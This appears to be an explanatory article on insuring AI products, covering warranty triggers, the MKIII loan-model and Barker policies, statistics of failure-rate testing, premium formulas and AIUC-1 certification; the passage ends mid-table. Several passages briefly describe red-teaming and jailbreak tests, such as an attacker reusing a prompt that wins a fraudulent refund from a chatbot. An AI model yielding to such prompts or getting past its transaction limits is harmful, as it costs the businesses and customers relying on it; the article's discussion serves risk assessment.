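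Armilla said that it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. One invented refund policy can't show that, because a chatbot that has always made up a policy once in every 50,000 conversations hasn't declined. Armilla may since have changed the condition for payment. Its current page gives the example of a retailer's chatbot that starts quoting a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer, and mentions no fall in accuracy. Only one of the page's three examples, a purchasing agent, involves an agreed "Model Metric". The page also says that coverage depends on the insurance policy's wording.

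A trigger based on decline is sensible for an insurer that wants to cover drift without paying for flaws the product had from the start. When the insurance backs a seller's warranty, though, the trigger rewards the seller for recording a low starting level. Suppose two sellers offer identical chatbots, each with a warranty that pays the customer if accuracy drops more than 5 points below its starting level. The first seller records a starting level of 95%, so its warranty pays when accuracy falls below 90%. The second tests its chatbot on unusually hard questions and records 90%, so its warranty pays only below 85%. In a year when accuracy is 87%, the first seller owes money and the second doesn't. The second seller can still advertise 95% unless the contract or the insurer forbids it.

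The incentive reverses when the policyholder wants the insurance to pay, as under a liability policy, because a high baseline makes a decline easier to show. Armilla therefore has good reason to check whether a liability customer has overstated its starting accuracy, while a warranty customer has reason to check whether the seller has understated it.

An absolute target avoids the baseline problem, but it is easier to meet when the guarantee covers only the tasks the product does well. Suppose 400,000 of the chatbot's 600,000 conversations are about deliveries, and it gets 97% of them right. The other 200,000 are refund disputes, and it gets 76% of those right. It makes 12,000 mistakes on deliveries and 48,000 on disputes, so its overall accuracy is 90% and it misses a 95% target. If the guarantee covers only deliveries, the chatbot beats the target by 2 percentage points, but the guarantee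 excludes four-fifths of the chatbot's mistakes.

Insurance that covers only some questions can still be honest, and it shows the retailer where it can rely on the chatbot and where it needs staff. But the seller can mislead buyers by advertising "insured 95% accuracy" and listing the covered questions only in an appendix.

### The insurance behind MKIII's loan model

MKIII, which had 11 employees when Lucas wrote about it, sells a model that helps credit unions and community banks decide whom to lend to. The model uses more than 4,000 variables about each borrower, and MKIII trained it on over 5 million loan records. One person spends three hours a day reviewing borderline cases. Munich Re and Armilla both present MKIII as a client and appear to have helped insure it.

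Munich Re's *Case Study*, dated August 2025, says that aiSure covers MKIII's losses from its model's inaccurate predictions, and that a primary insurer in the Munich Re group wrote the policy. On November 20, 2025, Armilla (2025) announced that it had evaluated the model's performance, fairness and robustness and issued a performance warranty backed by "A-rated global insurers". Lucas, summarizing the Financial Times, reported that Munich Re had agreed to cover the model directly, and that Armilla had evaluated it and helped obtain coverage from other reinsurers, including Greenlight Re.

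Later accounts differ on who backs MKIII. In a February press release, Instnt (2026), a fraud insurance company that works with MKIII, names only Munich Re as the backer of MKIII's model. On its current page, Armilla still says that MKIII's warranty is insured through its CLIP product. The simplest explanation is that Munich Re and the reinsurers Armilla brought in each insure part of the warranty. The companies haven't said publicly whether they share each loss, cover different lenders or cover different periods.

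Armilla's chief executive said the insurance pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted because of "excess errors" by the AI. According to Lucas, it doesn't cover defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or changes in regulation.

Suppose lenders use the model to make 5,000 loans, and it predicts that 4% of the borrowers will default. The lenders expect 200 defaults and set their interest rates to cover the losses. Instead, 300 borrowers default. Each default costs $8,000, so the extra 100 cost $800,000. If defaults on similar loans at other lenders rose by 30% because the economy weakened, the insurer could argue that even a good model would have produced 260 defaults. Only 40 would then count as excess errors, and the insurer would pay $320,000. If defaults elsewhere had risen by 50%, it would pay nothing.

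Whoever chooses the comparison therefore decides much of the claim's outcome, and neither insurer has published its method. The boundary is harder to find because Munich Re's aiSure page lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" as part of the MKIII coverage. If people lose their jobs in a recession and stop repaying loans, an insurer could call that an economic shock, while a lender could call it a shift in borrower behavior.

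MKIII's partners describe the protection more broadly. MeridianLink says on its *Mark III* page that lenders can offload credit risk, and Instnt refers in its press release to protecting every loan against "economic defaults". In the same release, MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler says Instnt's fraud insurance covers "the only gap" in MKIII's coverage. If Lucas is right about the exclusions, recessions are another, much larger gap. A credit union that relied on the press release could be left with most of its losses in a recession, when it most needs the insurance.

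MKIII also controls which loans are insured. Its software includes an "insurability API" that lets lenders see instantly which loans qualify, according to APCU/Center Parc, a credit union that signed up for it. This is a reasonable way to keep the insured loans similar to those the insurers assessed. But lenders can still make loans that don't qualify, and the model's record on insured loans is weak evidence of how it would perform on the rest. According to MeridianLink, more than 6,000 loans have been insured.

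Even the type of loan is unclear. Lucas describes MKIII's customers as mortgage lenders, but LoanStreet's *Mitigating Risk, Maximizing Return*, an advertisement for a webinar with MKIII's executives, describes the insured loans as unsecured personal loans. A mortgage lender can recover some of its loss after a default by selling the house, depending on the price. The same error in predicting defaults would therefore usually cost an unsecured lender a larger share of the loan.

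### Terms that can empty a guarantee

The first question about a guarantee is who decides whether the AI was right. For MKIII, payment records show which borrowers defaulted, even if the reason is debatable. A chatbot's answers have no such record, so someone has to judge whether they are correct. If the seller does this, it can decide whether it owes money. The customer may not be neutral either, because it gets paid when the answers are wrong. An outside reviewer who checks a random sample would be better, if the contract says who pays for the review and what counts as a correct answer.

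Labelling a model's outputs as right or wrong can be difficult under Munich Re's older insurance for companies' own models. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces human property valuers with AI. The insurance pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. To prove this, the bank would need to know how a human would have valued the same house at the same time. Valuers also disagree with one another, so one human valuation might not be enough proof.

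A sale price is a much clearer measure. Barker, another aiSure client, uses AI to value the computer chips that secure loans made through USD.AI, a crypto lending platform. If a borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than Barker predicted, Barker must cover the shortfall, and Munich Re reinsures that promise. Coverage is capped at 80% of Barker's valuation, according to *Upgrading to a Fully Insured sUSDai* (2026). For example, if Barker values the chips at $1 million, the borrower defaults owing $800,000 and the chips sell for $600,000, Barker owes $200,000.

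USD.AI limits each loan to 80% of the value of the chips, and an executive at the company that develops it told Reinsurance News that lenders have "100% coverage" of losses after a default. Lenders are fully covered only if the loan limit uses Barker's valuation or a lower one, and USD.AI also makes its own assessment. If it valued the same chips at $1.1 million and lent $880,000, the last $80,000 would not be covered. Whoever sells the chips may have little reason to seek a good price while Barker is paying the difference.

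Whether a guarantee pays also depends on the measurement window. If the retailer's chatbot is 96% accurate for eleven months and 85% accurate for one, its average for the year is just over 95%, so an annual guarantee pays nothing. A monthly guarantee would pay for 5,000 extra bad conversations in the poor month, or $25,000. Shorter windows also produce more misses by chance, so the insurer will charge more or lower the threshold. For loans, a short window undercounts defaults, because many borrowers who will eventually default haven't done so yet.

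Model updates are a particular problem for products built on someone else's foundation model. Armilla's 2024 sample policy excludes failures that occur because the seller changed its model in a way that affects performance. If the seller rewrites the chatbot's instructions in March and accuracy falls in April, the retailer may lose its coverage over a change it didn't make. It's less clear whether the retailer would be covered if the foundation model supplier made the change, since the exclusion mentions only changes by the seller. Munich Re reviews a seller's monitoring and retraining before offering coverage, which suggests that aiSure can allow some updates. An insurer still needs a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one.

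The same sample excludes data that is missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla tested. This protects the insurer from a customer who gives the model bad data. But shoppers often leave out order numbers or misremember dates, and a chatbot that fails whenever they do isn't very useful. The sample also excludes attacks, though Armilla may have relaxed that exclusion for some customers. It now gives the example of a bank's AI assistant whose warranty supports resistance to jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

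Some exclusions come from the seller's contract rather than the insurer's policy. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advises companies offering AI warranties that are not meant as insurance to exclude chance events beyond their control, because otherwise the warranty may look like an insurance product. Bertram says Mosaic's policy covers payments the vendor owes under its contract. If the vendor's guarantee excludes changes in regulation, for example, the insurer has nothing to reimburse when such a change makes the product inaccurate.

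A deductible has much the same effect as a lower target. If the insurer doesn't pay the first $50,000 of the retailer's loss, the chatbot can fall from 95% to about 93.3% before the insurer pays anything. Armilla's sample caps a customer's recovery at one year's cost of the model, about the same as the liability cap in an ordinary software contract, so the warranty makes the money easier to get but doesn't increase the amount. A vendor with Mosaic's coverage could owe more than the policy pays, because every customer uses the same model. If 200 retailers each lost $150,000 in the same year, the vendor would owe $30 million, roughly twice Mosaic's maximum.

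### What is known about claims

No figures on claims paid under aiSure, Mosaic's product or Armilla's warranty appear to be public. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of coverage has "claims experience" going back to 2018, but the article doesn't give the number of claims, the number paid or their cost. Several testimonials on Armilla's website are about winning business. Private AI's chief executive, for example, praises the warranty for speeding up sales to large companies, a benefit the seller gets even if the warranty never pays.

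Armilla says it can price AI risk without years of claims data because it can estimate how likely a model is to fail (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). That may be true, but outsiders can't check the estimates against actual failures. As with cybersecurity warranties, a count of paid claims wouldn't be enough. Insurers would also have to publish how many insured products missed their targets.

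## How test results become a failure rate and a price

An insurer with few past claims to study can test the product instead. Suppose it asks the retailer's chatbot 5,000 questions from ordinary shoppers and gets no dangerous answers. The chatbot could still be giving dangerous advice in 0.06% of conversations, or 600 in every million.

### What a clean test rules out

If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the true rate were higher, the insurer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing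 at least one failure.

At 600,000 conversations a year, that bound allows 360 dangerous answers. The chatbot in the earlier example gave a dangerous answer in one of every 50,000 conversations, or twelve a year, and it would pass all 5,000 tests about 90% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 50,000 takes 150,000 clean tests. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes 5,000 hours. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people use language models so much that failures too rare to appear in testing will still happen after release.

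Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, gives the rule of three along with two questions to ask when a study found no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The first question also applies to the chatbot, because a grader who doesn't know that a cake contains almond flour will mark a dangerous answer as correct. The bound therefore covers only the failures that the grader can recognize.

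If the test does find failures, the insurer can put a range around the measured accuracy. The textbook 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of a is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, it runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. But a perfect score makes the square root zero, so a chatbot that got 20 out of 20 would have an interval from 100% to 100%. The formula is also a little overconfident on less extreme scores. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals from 100 questions that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

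(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

This gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score on 20 questions, and 93.5% to 96.2% for 950 out of 1,000. An alternative, the exact binomial interval, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three and leaves out every rate that would make the observed result too unlikely. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

Rare failure rates may be measurable with fewer attempts than direct testing requires. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model trained to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. Two thousand attempts typically produced no insecure code, and measuring the rate directly took a few hundred thousand. Their method measures how the security training changed the probability of each next word, shifts the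 probabilities in the opposite direction until failures are common, counts the failures and extrapolates back to the original model. With about 1,000 graded attempts, it could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is much better than knowing only that the failure rate is below 0.06%. But the method needs the model's full word probabilities from before and after training, which the seller of a chatbot built on a rented model usually can't supply. It also measures only one specified failure on given prompts, so the insurer has to know which failure to test for.

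### Which conversations go into the test

These calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the conversations the chatbot will have. If the tests contain a different mix of cases, the measured accuracy can differ from the accuracy in use. In an example from Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), an image classifier gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. It scores 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's mix of cats and dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

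The retailer's chatbot, which is much better at delivery questions than at refund disputes, has the same problem. Its overall accuracy in actual use is 90%, but a test with 900 delivery questions and 100 disputes would give 94.9%. The seller could get this figure honestly, because delivery questions are easier to collect and grade. If the insurer knows the real mix of questions, it can correct the figure by reweighting the two scores.

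Related questions also make a test less informative than its size suggests. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) ran repeated trials of language models in games, where trials in the same condition shared a prompt and a history. Accounting for this overlap made the confidence intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tests, so widening an interval by that much is equivalent to running about a seventeenth as many tests. If the chatbot's 1,000 test conversations were that closely related, they would provide about as much information as 60 independent ones.

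*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking the chatbot the same 90 questions a hundred times each produces 9,000 answers and a very precise figure for those 90 questions. An insurer needs to know the accuracy on the wider population, and for that the number of different questions usually matters more than the number of repeats.

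Attack tests violate both assumptions. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail, and they choose each attempt in light of the last one. If the 5,000th attempt gets a fraudulent refund, the attacker can now use the same words every time, so the chatbot's failure rate isn't one in 5,000. If all 5,000 attempts fail, the rule of three still can't put a limit on the failure rate against a cleverer attacker. A high success rate for attackers doesn't mean that ordinary shoppers will often get bad answers.

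### What two points of accuracy are worth

Suppose an outside reviewer checks a random 500 of the chatbot's conversations each month, and the policy pays $10,000 for each month in which fewer than 465 (93%) are correct. Even if the chatbot's underlying accuracy never changes, its monthly score will vary by chance, so the insurer has to work out how often chance alone would trigger a payment. The number of correct conversations follows a binomial distribution, so the exact probability of a payment in a given month is the sum of the probabilities of every result from 0 to 464. The fair premium in the table is the average payout over twelve months, before adding the insurer's costs and profit.

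| True accuracy | Chance of a payment in a month | Fair annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.06% | $70 |
| 95% | 2.0% | $2,400 |
| 94% | 15.0% | $18,000 |
| 93% | 45.5% | $54,600 |
| 92% | 76.8% | $92,100 |

If a seller claims 95% accuracy for a product that is 93% accurate, an insurer that believes the claim charges $2,400 for coverage that costs it $54,600 on average, about 23 times the price.

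A seller that overstates its product's accuracy may not be lying, because it may not know the true figure. A test with 950 correct answers out of 1,000 is consistent with a true accuracy from 93.5% to 96.2%. The fair premium is $34,400 at the bottom of that range and less than $100 at the top. Narrowing the range to within half a percentage point of 95% would take about 7,300 test conversations. Even then, the fair premium at 94.5% would be $7,500, three times the premium at 95%.

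The threshold has a similar effect on the price. If the policy paid whenever fewer than 470 answers were correct, the fair premium for a chatbot that really is 95% accurate would rise from $2,400 to $15,700. A single mistake is enough to miss a target of 100%. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter at Munich Re, told Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, that the price depends on whether the guarantee is set at 99% or 100%. He was discussing a company that guaranteed its software would find every fault in customers' solar panels and raise no false alarms.

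One payout is weak evidence that the seller exaggerated. With the original threshold, a chatbot that is 95% accurate all year has a 21% chance of causing at least one payout. Three or more would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that with such a chatbot is only about 0.15%. A 93% accurate chatbot would average five or six payouts. The insurer can use the payout record to set the renewal price, but by then it has paid the first year's losses.

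### From a failure rate to a premium

Liability insurance is harder to price because a wrong answer usually doesn't lead to a claim. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation risk loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They don't supply values, so this example uses invented ones for the retailer's chatbot. The chatbot gives twelve dangerous answers a year. If one in 40 such answers leads to a claim, there is one claim for every 2 million conversations.

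| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The average cost of a claim | $80,000 |
| Probability | The chance that one conversation leads to a claim | 1 in 2 million |
| Exposure | How much customers use the product | 600,000 conversations |
| System specifications | An adjustment for the product's design and safeguards | 0.9 |
| Sector | An adjustment for the industry | 1.1 |
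| Accumulation risk loading | An extra charge for losses that hit many policyholders at once | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium kept as profit | 10% |

The first three factors give an expected loss of $24,000 a year (0.3 claims × $80,000). The adjustments raise it to $28,512, and dividing that by 0.9 gives a premium of $31,680.

An insurer can estimate severity from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. A human employee who gives a shopper the same wrong advice about an allergy creates much the same legal claim. Insurers normally measure exposure by revenue or company size, but Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI usage directly. The adjustment for safeguards can be large in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues cite differences of up to about 40% for nuclear plants and discounts of up to 25% for companies with good cybersecurity.

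This formula makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If the insurer tested the chatbot with its output filter switched on, the measured probability already includes the filter's benefit, and a further discount for the filter would make the premium too low. The formula also has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commissions and the cost of the tests. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how companies adopt AI, includes an expense charge in its premium. If expenses took another 30% of the chatbot's premium, the price would be $47,520.

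The probability is the biggest difficulty. The $31,680 premium assumes one dangerous answer in 50,000 conversations, but 5,000 clean tests only show that the rate is probably below one in 1,667. At that upper bound, the premium would be $950,400, almost four times what the retailer pays for the chatbot, and nobody would buy the policy. So the insurer has to choose a rate between the two, using its judgment about the product's design and what it knows about similar products.

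Gallagher Re argues that poor methods of assessing AI models already leave reinsurers charging for uncertainty rather than actual risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Gallagher Re is paid to arrange reinsurance, so it would benefit from lower prices and more sales. The calculation above suggests that the uncertainty is real, and charging for it isn't necessarily a mistake.

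The predicted number of incidents also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries to predict incidents, then repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful output, the second adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the third also adds gibberish. Gibberish rarely leads to a lawsuit, though, and an insurer wants the definition closest to what its policy covers.

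### Tests in place of claims

Insurers normally estimate failure rates from past claims, but AI has little loss history, so CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers need such data but doubt that claims records alone will ever be enough. By their figures, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months, so a three-year claims history would mostly describe products that no longer exist.

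They propose using tests instead of claims records and industry averages because a test measures a particular product in its current form. A claims record describes the product's predecessors, and an industry average hides the differences between products built on the same foundation model.

Insurers have priced a new technology with little claims data before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that they had the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 reactor-years. But a nuclear plant changes much less from year to year than a chatbot does, and one good estimate doesn't show that insurers are generally good at estimating the risks of new technologies.

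Test scores probably predict insured losses better for some types of policy than for others. Under a performance guarantee, the test can measure the same thing that triggers a payout. If the insurer and the reviewer grade the same kinds of conversation in the same way, a good test should predict payouts well. Bärnreuther says plentiful data makes pricing easy, and gives the example of credit card fraud, where a model faces thousands of attempts a day.

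With liability insurance, a failure found in testing leads to a claim only if the shopper believes the answer, eats the cake, gets hurt and finds a lawyer. Trout and colleagues treat the question as open. They expect insurers to learn from the first few years of audits which evaluations are the most predictive.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tested pricing based on records of what an AI agent did. On simulated losses, these prices missed the correct figure by an average of $569, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product. The simulation gave each episode a hidden chance of failure, based on published benchmark results, and then used that chance to generate the agent's behavior, so the link between behavior and risk was built in. The experiment shows that an insurer could profit from such a link if it exists, but not how strong the link is among real policyholders.

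Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are a weaker guide than a test of the insured product. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re told Global Reinsurance that they indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails and how often. Princeton researchers reached a similar view after more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models. They call accuracy necessary but insufficient, and say their preliminary findings match field reports that AI agents do worse in use than on benchmarks.

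### When the product or the world changes

Even an excellent test measures the chatbot's performance only on the day of the test. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways that performance can drift afterwards. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. If refund disputes rise from a third of conversations to half after Christmas, the chatbot's accuracy falls from 90% to 86.5%, even though it handles each type of conversation as well as before. Concept drift is a change in the right answer. If the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, an answer that was correct in December is wrong in January.

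Munich Re has lost money because of this kind of change. Bärnreuther described an insured model for detecting credit card fraud that had learned to treat short-notice hotel bookings as suspicious. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ordinary customers started making such bookings, and the model flagged more honest customers and missed more fraud. The team couldn't retrain it fast enough, which led to several small losses. He also mentioned a company that lost more than $300 million when its AI kept overvaluing houses after prices fell.

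A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because more conversations from last year only make last year's figure more precise. For the policy that pays $10,000 for a bad month, the fair premium is $2,400 for a year at 95% accuracy. If the chatbot is 95% accurate for six months and 93% accurate for the next six, the insurer should expect to pay about $28,500. According to Bärnreuther, Munich Re limits its exposure by selling one-year policies and by judging how quickly the client's team could retrain the model. Judging by the fraud model, the team's retraining speed seems at least as important as the accuracy score. Insurers can also keep testing during the year.

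### Average accuracy and the worst loss

At 95% accuracy, the chatbot's ordinary mistakes cost the retailer $150,000 a year. If one of them instead leads to a $5 million lawsuit, the total cost rises more than 30-fold while the accuracy stays at 95%.

Policies with the same expected loss can require very different amounts of capital. A 50% chance of losing $100,000 in a year and a 1% chance of losing $5 million both cost $50,000 a year on average. An insurer with 100 independent policies of the first kind expects to pay $5 million a year and will almost never pay more than $6.5 million. With 100 of the second kind, it also expects to pay $5 million, but it has about an 8% chance of paying $15 million or more. It therefore needs far more capital to survive the bad years, and it has to charge for that. If the insured products share a foundation model, their losses may not be independent, which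 would make the bad years worse.

The premium formula has no separate charge for stress losses, although the insurer can include them in another factor. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* adds such a charge and multiplies it by 2.56, but that number comes from the simulation's assumptions. Trout and colleagues warn that if a few huge losses dominate the total, selling more policies could increase the insurer's risk faster than its premiums.

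They suggest using red teaming to estimate the upper end of the range. The testers might try to find the most sensitive data the chatbot will leak, or the largest refund it will wrongly approve. This is much more useful than an accuracy score, but the chatbot could still fail in worse ways than the testers find. A fixed limit in the retailer's payment software is a better guarantee. If the software blocks any refund above $200, no prompt can make the chatbot issue a larger one, although an attacker who repeats the same trick a thousand times can still take $200,000.

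## Audits and attack tests used to insure AI agents

A seller that has tested its chatbot against attackers and capped its refunds still has to prove both to an insurer. To help provide that proof, sellers can pay AIUC to test their agents against AIUC-1, the standard it publishes for AI agents. AIUC issues certificates and arranges insurance for sellers whose agents pass. Sellers also show the certificate to customers who want evidence that an agent is safe to use.

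An AIUC-1 certificate is poor evidence for many of the performance claims sellers make. Intercom was an early AIUC customer, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers. Fin's glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* describes the certificate as a way to judge whether an agent has "appropriate controls". AIUC-1 sets no minimum resolution rate, so a certificate doesn't support Intercom's claim of a 76% resolution rate for Fin.

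### What the standard requires

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. It attached the July 15, 2026 release to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The requirements are numbered up to 53, but AIUC has merged two of them into others, which leaves 51.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
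| Security | 10 | Test the agent against attackers |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations (invented answers) |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan what to do when the agent fails |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent in cyberattacks |

The compliance tracker Trustline lists only 49 requirements. It leaves out the ones on leaked passwords and on security flaws in code that an agent writes, so it probably follows an earlier release.

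At least five of the 51 requirements are optional, including flagging risky answers for a person to review and monitoring the agent's risks while it is in use. The certificate alone doesn't show whether the seller adopted the monitoring requirement, which an insurer worried about drift would want to know.

The most useful requirement for the retailer's refund chatbot is probably the one on tool calls, the actions an agent takes in other software. The seller should restrict the agent to approved actions, cap its transactions and log what it does. AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The seller would show the settings that limit refunds, and a tester would try to get past them. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a certified agent may issue refunds without that approval.

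### From application to certificate

The seller first defines the agent it wants to certify, including the tools the agent can use and the data it can access. The seller then submits policies, configuration settings, logs, screenshots and contracts. For copyright, Trustline lists the model supplier's contract as the evidence, so an indemnity from OpenAI or Anthropic can help a seller meet the standard. For the two society requirements, the main evidence is the foundation model developer's own test results, which may be informative about the model but don't come from tests of the seller's agent.

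An outside auditor reviews this material. The audit firm Sensiba says the auditor has to look at production code, configuration and logs, which is a more serious check than reading policies. AIUC itself accredits the auditors, including Schellman, the first to be accredited, and Sensiba, whose accreditation is provisional. The British standards company BSI also audits operational controls for the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

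AIUC runs the technical tests. In the process described in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC also looks for gaps in the seller's controls and helps the seller close them before testing begins. Schellman then does the audit, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* gives the auditor a larger role in finding gaps, so the division of work may vary. In both versions, the auditor sends AIUC a report, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate.

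Six requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months, covering attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and tool calls. For five of the six, the company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. AIUC counts as a third party because it didn't build the agent, but it may have helped the seller prepare for the test, and it earns money if the seller later buys insurance.

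The audit of controls happens once a year. Why You Should Join says that eligibility for insurance and its price depend mainly on the audit report and the record of changes to the agent. A safer agent can get a higher limit or a smaller retention, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. A seller must fix any serious problems before it can buy coverage. AIUC doesn't appear to publish how much a better test result lowers the price.

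Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on tests and to use audit reports to speed up underwriting. They suggest that reinsurers might make some standards a minimum condition for coverage. The paper's co-authors include people from AIUC, which would benefit directly if insurers chose its standard, but also people from QBE, Generali and the broker Aon, which would pay for bad tests or lose clients over them.

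### The hallucination requirement, from wording to test

Under requirement D001, which is one sentence long, the company must implement safeguards against hallucinated outputs. AIUC adds that the company should check facts or flag uncertain answers, and validate its sources, for example by requiring citations. Displaying a confidence level is optional.

Trustline describes the evidence as settings that compare answers with source documents, plus screenshots of the citations that users see. For the retailer's chatbot, the seller might submit a screenshot of an answer about returns with a link to the retailer's returns page. The screenshot is good evidence that the feature exists, but the chatbot could link to the right page and still tell the shopper that the returns period is 30 days when the page gives 14.

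A separate requirement, D002, should catch this. Under it, outside experts must test for hallucinations at least every three months, and the company must record the scope, the results and its response. The scope depends on the company's risk taxonomy, a list of possible failures that the company writes and ranks by severity. If it ranks a wrong returns period as minor and a wrong allergy answer as severe, most of the tests may be about allergies. That priority is sensible for a liability insurer, but the retailer would learn little about how the agent handles refunds.

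The published text doesn't give a pass mark for D002 or any of the other tests. Why You Should Join says AIUC retests failed cases until they pass, which makes the final score hard to interpret. Suppose AIUC asks the chatbot 400 questions about store policy and it invents answers to 20 of them (5%). The seller writes a correction for each one, and the chatbot passes all 20 on the second attempt. If the corrections help only with those questions, the chatbot will still invent about 5% of its answers to new ones. If the seller instead gave the chatbot access to the current returns policy, it might have fixed the underlying problem. Asking 400 new questions could show whether the problem was fixed, but repeating the 20 failed ones can't. An insurer should ask for the first-round score and whether the retest used new questions.

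AIUC-1 comes closest to giving a performance number in its requirement on approving changes. AIUC gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of something that one of the seller's managers must approve. If the chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, its errors would double and cost the retailer another $150,000 a year, but the change would be smaller than the one in AIUC's example.

A third requirement, E003, covers what happens after a hallucination costs customers a substantial amount of money. The company needs a plan that identifies who is responsible and describes how to tell customers and limit the damage, such as by shutting the agent down. The plan can greatly reduce an insurer's losses, though it doesn't reduce the number of hallucinations. If a bad update made the retailer's chatbot misstate the refund policy in 5% of its conversations, it would mislead about 80 shoppers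 a day. Shutting it down after one day instead of thirty would spare more than 2,300 shoppers.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had insured its AI voice agents through AIUC. Companies use these agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, which ElevenLabs describes as "confirming their robustness".

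That is an average of about 417 tests per category. ElevenLabs didn't announce how many tests the agents failed at first, how serious the failures were or how many it had to fix. Even if an agent handled 417 random calls without failing, its true failure rate could still be 0.7%, and attack tests aren't random calls. The number of tests mainly shows that AIUC made a substantial effort. An insurer would learn more from the number of failures in each category.

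ElevenLabs' announcement says companies can now insure against risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist, describes coverage for data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes the policy to "leading insurers" without naming any. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the policy's limit, price, retention or exclusions. AIUC advertises limits of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less.

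It's also unclear how far the insurance protects ElevenLabs' customers. The company says its platform powers over three million agents, so AIUC ran about one test for every 500 of them. Customers give these agents their own instructions, data and tools. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents deployed by customers, which could lead a customer to think its own agent is already certified.

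ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75% of the way towards certification". The customer has to complete the rest, which took four weeks for one company whose agent answers property inquiries. If the retailer built a refund agent on the platform, the remaining work would probably include testing its own refund limits, which stop an attacker from taking its money. AIUC warns in its filing that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular deployment is properly configured. A retailer would want written confirmation of whether its agent needs its own certificate for the insurance to apply.

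ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor to the standard, according to its *What is AIUC-1*. It's normal for companies to help write the standards they follow, and a voice agent company knows a lot about how voice agents fail. But it also has an interest in requirements its product can meet.

### Whether other standards require a measured result

AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent but doesn't publish the score it needs. The main alternatives require even less measurement of an agent's behavior.

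| Framework | What an auditor examines | Score the agent must reach |
|---|---|---|
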